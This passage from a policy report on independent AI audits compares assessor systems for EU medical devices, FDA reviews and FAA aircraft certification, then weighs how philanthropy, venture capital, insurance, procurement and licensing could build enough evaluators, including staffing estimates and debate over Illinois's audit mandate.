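The European Union adopted a much stricter regulation in 2017. It required better clinical evidence, including for devices already on sale. Every notified body also had to qualify again before it could issue certificates under the new rules, and only 18 had done so by 2020, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025). The regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of COVID-19. The table uses figures from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Survey results of the 20th NB survey* (2026),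 which covers every notified body.

| Date | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Applications per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 2,721 | 340 | 8.0 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 4.1 |
| February 2024 | 20,424 | 6,978 | 2.9 |
| February 2025 | 28,489 | 12,177 | 2.3 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 1.8 |

By late 2022 the original deadline had become unrealistic. More than 17,000 certificates under the old law would expire by the end of 2024, as McCarty reported in *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (2022). In the first 17 months of the new rules, notified bodies had issued 1,650 new certificates, or about 97 a month. At that rate, issuing 17,000 would have taken almost 15 years.

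Hospitals risked losing devices that worked well, so in 2023 legislators conditionally extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. Capacity has since grown. In February 2026 there were 52 notified bodies for medical devices, and they had issued about 490 certificates a month over the previous year, five times the early rate.

The remaining gap between applications and certificates does not equal the number of applications still waiting, because about 9,700 of the applications were for changes to devices that already had certificates, and one application can lead to several certificates. Only about 9,700 of the certificates were first-time ones, so the total number of certificates exaggerates how many devices have moved to the new system.

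Notified bodies no longer seem to be the main cause of delay. At the end of 2025, 48 of the 52 notified bodies were taking new clients, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Survey results of the 19th NB survey* (2026). The same number reported that manufacturers had asked to submit their technical documents late. In the next survey, only 14 said that more than half of applications arrived complete. These answers come from the notified bodies, which have a reason to blame manufacturers, but American defence contractors were also often unready for their cybersecurity assessments. Extending the deadlines may have made this worse by rewarding companies that waited.

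Certification is still slow. After signing a contract, most notified bodies take 13 to 18 months to certify a company's quality management, and many take longer if they must also examine a product. The Commission's evaluation found that the regulation was making devices safer, but often at disproportionate cost. More than half of Europe's device companies have reduced their product ranges to cope with the rules, according to a study for the Commission cited by RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists. Nobody can say whether the safety gains justify the losses, because Europe had no consolidated statistics on device safety before the regulation.

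### The latest European reform

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the system. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would remove the five-year limit on how long certificates last. Notified bodies would instead review devices periodically, with more attention to riskier ones, and would do less work on many low- and medium-risk devices. The Commission estimates this would save more than €3 billion a year. Parliament was still considering the proposal in March 2026, according to its Members' Research Service (2026).

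The proposal would reduce the number of routine checks on products but strengthen supervision of the notified bodies that do them. Experts from the Commission and other countries would help monitor these bodies, and the Commission could charge fees for this work.

### Private reviewers in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most new medical devices itself. Since the late 1990s, it has let makers of many low- and moderate-risk devices pay an accredited private reviewer instead. The reviewer examines the application and makes a recommendation, but the FDA makes the final decision.

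Only a small minority of medical device applications have gone to private reviewers. A company could already get an FDA review for a moderate fee, so it would pay a private reviewer mainly to save time. But FDA staff often repeated the reviewer's work, which removed much of that advantage, and in 2017 Congress told the agency to stop routinely doing so.

The FDA makes the final decision, which limits the damage a lenient reviewer can do, but the programme has added little review capacity. Europe made private assessment compulsory and got thousands of specialists, along with the PIP implant scandal and the backlog. A voluntary scheme for AI would offer developers even less than the American one offers device makers, because developers don't need government approval to release a model and so have no queue to avoid.

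### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it delegates much of the technical work to manufacturers' own employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees were authorised to act for the agency, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

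Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave it false readings. During development, Boeing had made MCAS about four times as powerful, but key FAA officials did not know this.

Several official inquiries examined how the FAA had certified the design. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated about a third of the certification plans to Boeing at the start and about nine tenths by late 2016. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it properly, and that some Boeing employees who acted for the agency faced undue pressure. A congressional committee published a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of responding employees reported such pressure. A committee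 appointed by the Transportation Secretary was more favourable and recommended keeping delegation.

We can't tell from these findings whether FAA engineers would have caught the fault if they had done all the work themselves. Boeing also withheld information, and admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But the agency had delegated so much that it had trouble noticing when Boeing left something out.

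Congress reformed delegation in December 2020 but kept it. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf and assign them an adviser from its own staff. It must also review critical assumptions about a new design before delegating work on them, and Boeing's managers can face penalties for interfering. In 2024 an expert panel found that interference had become harder, but managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions.

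Boeing's representatives had daily access to the engineers and their data, which is what AI evaluators want most, but they depended on Boeing for their careers. METR's evaluators at Anthropic are more independent because METR pays them from donations. But METR can only publish its concerns, while Boeing's representatives could refuse an approval that Boeing needed.

### Approving assessors in time

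In accounting and medical devices, new laws created work for assessors almost at once, but only device makers faced a severe shortage of them. Accounting was already a large profession in 2002, and the PCAOB let existing firms register and keep working before it inspected them. European governments made notified bodies, the assessors for medical devices, show they were competent before they could assess devices under the new law. The Commission's evaluation found that this approval process was slow and fragmented, and 12 applications from would-be notified bodies were still pending in October 2025.

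A small delay in approving evaluators can have lasting effects. Suppose a law requires 60 AI evaluations a year. Approved evaluators can do 20 in the first year, and their capacity grows by 20 each year. If approvals start a year late, nobody can do evaluations in the first year.

| Unfinished evaluations at the end of year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals on time | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
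| Approvals a year late | 60 | 100 | 120 | 120 | 100 | 60 | 0 |

The one-year delay doubles the backlog's peak size and adds two years to the time needed to clear it. Even with timely approvals, the backlog lasts until the fifth year, although evaluators can keep up with new work from the third year.

Registering evaluators first and inspecting them later would avoid much of this delay, but some bad ones might work in the meantime. That risk would matter more if a certificate also protected developers from lawsuits. A legislature could also start with a narrow mandate that covers only a handful of frontier developers. This would require far fewer people than Europe's notified bodies, which have about 6,200 full-time-equivalent staff for roughly 13,600 device clients.

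### Checking the checkers

Andersen, TÜV Rheinland and Boeing's representatives were all officially recognized, but that did not protect the public when nobody examined their work closely enough. The reforms had independent people recheck the evidence. Inspectors read audit papers, joint teams visited notified bodies, and FAA staff reviewed critical assumptions. The best evidence that such checks help comes from accounting, and the repeat measurements in the Gujarat experiment are consistent with it. The device and aircraft reforms plausibly help too, but neither has a comparison group.

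| | Accounting | European medical devices | American aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the original check? | Private accounting firms | Mostly private notified bodies | Largely the manufacturer's employees |
| Who chooses them? | A committee of the client's independent directors | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, with FAA approval |
| Who checks the checkers? | The PCAOB | National authorities, with foreign and Commission experts | The FAA |

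Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. The KPMG case suggests that such a body would need to keep its inspection plans secret and set limits on its employees taking jobs at the firms they inspect.

### Faster products and weaker standards

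AI products change much faster than medical devices. At the usual pace of European device certification, a developer that released a model every two months would release another six to nine before the first was certified. Changes are a heavy burden even for notified bodies, making up about 30% of all applications. The Commission's proposal would let a manufacturer and its notified body agree in advance which changes need approval.

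An AI developer and its evaluator could do the same, for example by agreeing that a new training run requires new tests but a change to the user interface does not. But a small amount of extra training can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. They would also combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, with automated monitoring of the product.

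AI evaluators also have weaker standards to work from than accountants do, and no test as simple as the laboratory one that could have distinguished PIP's industrial silicone from the approved kind. Aircraft certification also had mature standards, but they failed on an unfamiliar system, and AI evaluators face unfamiliar systems much more often. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a fault in that system, MCAS, and respond within seconds. American accident investigators found that this assumption took too little account of the many alarms that could sound at once.

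A body that supervised AI evaluators could check whether they had run the tests they described, had the access they claimed and reported what they could not examine, even though it could not yet reliably judge whether their conclusions about a model were right. For example, if an evaluator tested only a version of a model that refused to help with cyberattacks, then declared the model unable to help with them, an inspector could identify the error without knowing how dangerous the model was.

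## How the five approaches depend on and undercut one another

Each of the five approaches is strong where some of the others are weak. In the table, E marks a judgement based on evidence from AI or an older market, and A marks one based on argument. Reversibility is how easily people can undo a mistake.

| | Philanthropy | Venture capital | Insurance | Procurement | Licensing and mandates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
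| Speed | Fast: donors committed $71 million to METR in six months (E) | Fast: Arena claimed $100 million in annualised revenue about a year after its first product (E) | Medium: insurers have few past claims to set prices from (A) | Mixed: a buyer can act at its next contract, but CMMC took years (E) | Slow: Illinois audits start in 2028 (E) |
| Likely scale | Limited: METR cannot find enough suitable staff (E) | Large for product tests: Arena and Vals have many customers (E) | Medium: many firms sell agents, but most will buy small policies (A) | Large: CMMC attracted more than 1,100 assessors (E) | Large if the law is broad: European device law supports about 6,200 staff (E) |
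| Independence from developers | Fairly high: METR takes no payment from developers (E) | Low: developers are among Arena's main customers (E) | Medium: an insurer loses money on a bad pass if it bears enough of the claim (A) | Low: vendors choose and pay their assessors under SOC 2 and CMMC (E) | Medium: Illinois bans shared financial interests, but developers choose their auditors (E) |
| Attention to catastrophic harm | High: donors funded METR and RAND to study dangerous capabilities (E) | Low: few customers would pay for such tests (A) | Low: policy limits cap the insurer's loss (A) | Low: most victims would be outside the contract (A) | High: Illinois's audit law centres on it (E) |
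| Attention to everyday harm | Low: large donors seem to worry more about catastrophes (A) | High: Vals tests legal and financial work (E) | High: AIUC-1 requires quarterly tests for common failures (E) | Medium: buyers care most about harm to themselves (A) | Low so far: Illinois's audits do not cover most everyday uses (E) |
| Reversibility | High: a donor can decline to renew a grant (A) | Medium: customers can leave, but investors will defend the product (A) | High: an insurer can change its terms at renewal (A) | High: the Pentagon dropped outside assessments within about two months (E) | Low: Europe had to change the law to extend its device deadlines (E) |

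Most judgements about insurance rest on argument because AI insurers have published so little about their policies and losses. Brundage said "insurance moves fast," according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, and he expects insurers and large buyers to push developers towards audits even without a law. His prediction is plausible for AI agents, but no insurer is known to have made a frontier developer accept a deep audit.

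A rule that is easy to reverse does less harm if it turns out to be bad, but it also gives evaluation companies less reason to hire. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on AI assessment in the Global South, argues that procurement survives political cycles better than separate AI laws do. CMMC is a counterexample, because the Pentagon could drop its outside assessments with an instruction to contracting officers, whereas Illinois would have to pass another law to drop its audits.

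### What each approach needs from the others

Insurers and buyers need a recognised standard, since otherwise each of them has to decide what a good evaluation looks like. Fathom reports in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the companies it spoke to that use AI were building their own safeguards largely from scratch. A standard would be even more useful if several countries accepted it, because a developer could then use much of the same evidence in all of them.

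Donors can pay for the methods behind a standard before anyone is ready to buy them. In August 2026 AVERI reported on a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. The test ran inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that hides data even from the computer's owner. Google and AVERI both had to approve the software before it ran. The setup kept Google from reading AVERI's questions and prevented AVERI from copying the model. According to MINT Research, the technical report put the extra computing cost below 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were the main expense.

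In the pilot, AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was secure. The model also fitted on a single chip, unlike the largest models. Even so, auditors in Illinois may need a similar system in 2028, and a company that paid to develop one would have trouble stopping competitors from using the same approach.

Investors will fund evaluation companies only if they expect those companies to find customers. Miller (2025) reported that only a handful of companies independently audited automated decision tools, such as those that screen job applicants, and that a proposed Californian law could spur the industry's growth. Some evaluations may never attract customers without such a law. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine how a model behaved during training as well as the finished product, but MINT Research reports that Apollo doubts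 it can sell this to developers as help with debugging. Developers' own engineers are best at finding the faults they already look for, and developers have the least reason to examine the cases where outside scrutiny is most needed.

Licensing needs evaluators and criteria that already exist. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government tests of frontier models. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer, argues that the order created a compulsory licence in practice. According to the essay, the government revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and had OpenAI limit GPT 5.6 to a few American companies, although nobody knew what a developer had to do to win approval. CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of this period. The essay is a critic's account, and its author claims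 not to speak for OpenAI, one of the companies affected. Still, a regulator without criteria or experts has an obvious reason to keep refusing approval.

Mandates can help the other approaches in return. An insurer with 100 clients that use the same model could read the developer's published audit instead of negotiating for access, and a hospital could do the same before buying. However, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether the public versions of Illinois's audit reports will influence companies that build on the audited models. If redactions remove most of the useful evidence, insurers and buyers will still need their own tests.

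### How they get in each other's way

Free evaluations could put paid evaluators out of business. AVERI took no payment from Google for its pilot, and METR does not charge for its risk assessments. A developer that can get a respected assessment for nothing has less reason to spend $1 million on one, and investors may avoid a business whose competitors charge nothing. There is no evidence yet that this has happened, and METR is too small to assess every developer. Donors could reduce the risk by funding new methods and first attempts and leaving routine audits to paid evaluators. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding for such audits and a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select".

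Commercial contracts could also draw staff away from non-profits. If Anthropic spent its expected $1 billion evenly over five years, the $200 million a year would pay for about 430 people at AVERI's planned cost of about $464,000 per person. That may be more than the whole field employed in January 2026. Much of the money may go on other things, and nobody has shown that Accenture is hiring from METR or Apollo. But high pay has already changed where AI researchers work. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs now go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). If researchers moved from METR to Accenture, less of the field's capacity would be independent of developers' money.

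A weak certificate can undermine a strict one. Return to the ten banks that each bring a developer $8 million in yearly profit and each have a 5% chance of leaving if it refuses a $1 million audit. Together they put $4 million of expected profit at risk, so the developer agrees to the audit. Now suppose eight of them decide to accept a cheap certificate instead. The other two put only

2 × 0.05 × $8 million = $800,000

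at risk, and the developer refuses. Two customers still want the strict audit, but neither can get it.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects competition between licensed verifiers to have this effect, because developers will prefer those that are fast and cheap. He doubts that penalties will prevent it, and cites a fine of just $745,000 for the accountants of FTX, a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange. His prediction is too strong if buyers can tell certificates apart, for example because each one states its assurance level. A cheap certificate would then be useful for low-risk products.

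Mandates might also discourage more ambitious voluntary work. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when they need an assessment only to comply with the law (*'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). He said this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Californian legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, replies that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing merely for show. Both could be right, depending on the company. Anthropic already gives METR more access than Illinois's compliance audit is likely to need, and might reduce that access once the audit satisfied the law. But a mandate would also require developers that currently allow no outside audit to accept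 one.

### How many evaluators would audits need?

The number of full-time evaluators that a programme of audits needs is

*D* × *A* × *M* ÷ 12

where *D* is the number of developers, *A* is the number of audits each has in a year, and *M* is the person-months per audit. Suppose six developers each have two audits a year, and each audit takes 60 person-months, or 20 people for three months. The audits need 6 × 2 × 60 ÷ 12 = 60 evaluators.

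| Case | Developers | Audits a year | Person-months per audit | Full-time evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| One audit a year, as in Illinois | 6 | 1 | 60 | 30 |
| Shorter audits | 6 | 2 | 26 | 26 |
| Twice as many developers | 12 | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| An audit every two months | 6 | 6 | 60 | 180 |
| More developers and frequent, longer audits | 12 | 6 | 120 | 720 |

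The lowest price Brundage and colleagues give for a moderate-level audit is $1 million, which would pay for the 26 person-months at AVERI's cost per person. At that rate, the 60 evaluators in the starting case would cost about $28 million a year, well under half of what METR raised in six months.

The starting case needs sixty people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the field employs a few hundred, but most of them are busy. METR and Apollo together had 36 to 70 staff when the estimate appeared, so the starting case could occupy all of them. If every audit fell in the same three months, the same work would need 240 people at once. The last case in the table would probably need more people than the whole field had.

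However, much of a compliance audit does not require a specialist in frontier models. Brundage told Kahn that existing accounting, assurance and testing firms could enter the market. If these firms did two thirds of each audit, the starting case would need only 20 specialists. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics, including graduate students, who have many of the right technical skills. If 240 of them each gave a quarter of their time, they would equal 60 full-time evaluators.

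### Should mandates wait for capacity?

In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argued that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for the audits the bill required. It said developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. It asked legislators to remove the audits, or to commission a study and delay them until the standards, auditors and methods existed.

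The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) replies that the start date gives everyone time to prepare and that the law itself will make the field grow. It also calls the audit relatively modest, because the audit covers only compliance with the developer's own safety framework. That answers much of NetChoice's objection, but some frameworks contain phrases, such as "we may also solicit external expert input", that no auditor can meaningfully check.

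Phased start dates have a mixed record. The number of CMMC assessors grew rapidly before the wider requirement was due, which suggests that a deadline can attract supply in advance. Europe's device rules also had a phased start, but a severe backlog followed because governments were slow to approve assessors and thousands of manufacturers needed certificates. Illinois avoids both causes by covering very few companies and not requiring official approval of auditors. Auditing six developers once a year would take about 30 people, and the state has allowed almost 18 months to find them. A shortage severe enough to make compliance impossible therefore seems unlikely, although some of the first audits may be poor.

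Pilots show that some evaluation capacity develops without mandates. AVERI tested Google's model before any law required it, and OpenAI invited four evaluators. There is precedent in older industries. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an inspection association that became the first TÜV, according to Tech Policy Press. But factory owners risked losing their own buildings, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers to the developer. Developers also choose what a voluntary pilot covers and what becomes public; Google's pilot, for example, produced no published safety score.

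The argument for waiting to require audits is also several years old. When the NTIA, a US government agency, consulted on AI accountability in 2023, one business group opposed compulsory audits in employment because there were no accepted standards for bias yet. Since then, AIUC has written a standard for AI agents, a product companies want to sell, but nobody has produced a comparable standard for auditing frontier developers. Auditing capacity seems to grow without a mandate mainly where customers already want the result.

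If audits became compulsory only once there were enough experienced auditors, developers could also delay the requirement. Evaluators learn to audit frontier developers partly by working inside them, and developers decide whom to let in, so a developer could postpone audits by refusing access. Setting a fixed date removes the incentive to refuse. New York's RAISE Act originally included an audit requirement too, but legislators removed it after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center. A promise to add audits later could be just as vulnerable to industry pressure.

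NetChoice's position is stronger when applied to licences to release a model. If Illinois developers cannot find a good auditor, they will likely end up with a weak report or a fine. If a release licence depends on an evaluation that nobody can perform, the regulator has to block every model or approve models without evidence. UK AISI has said that the science is "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. A legislature could therefore require compliance audits now and wait to require safety certificates until evaluators have shown that separate teams reach similar conclusions about the same model.

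Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators have an incentive to cut corners when demand far exceeds what they can supply. They recommend public reports, at least quarterly, on how much audit capacity exists and how good it is. With those figures, a legislature could keep a fixed start date for auditing the largest developers and extend the audit requirement to smaller ones as the number of competent auditors grew.
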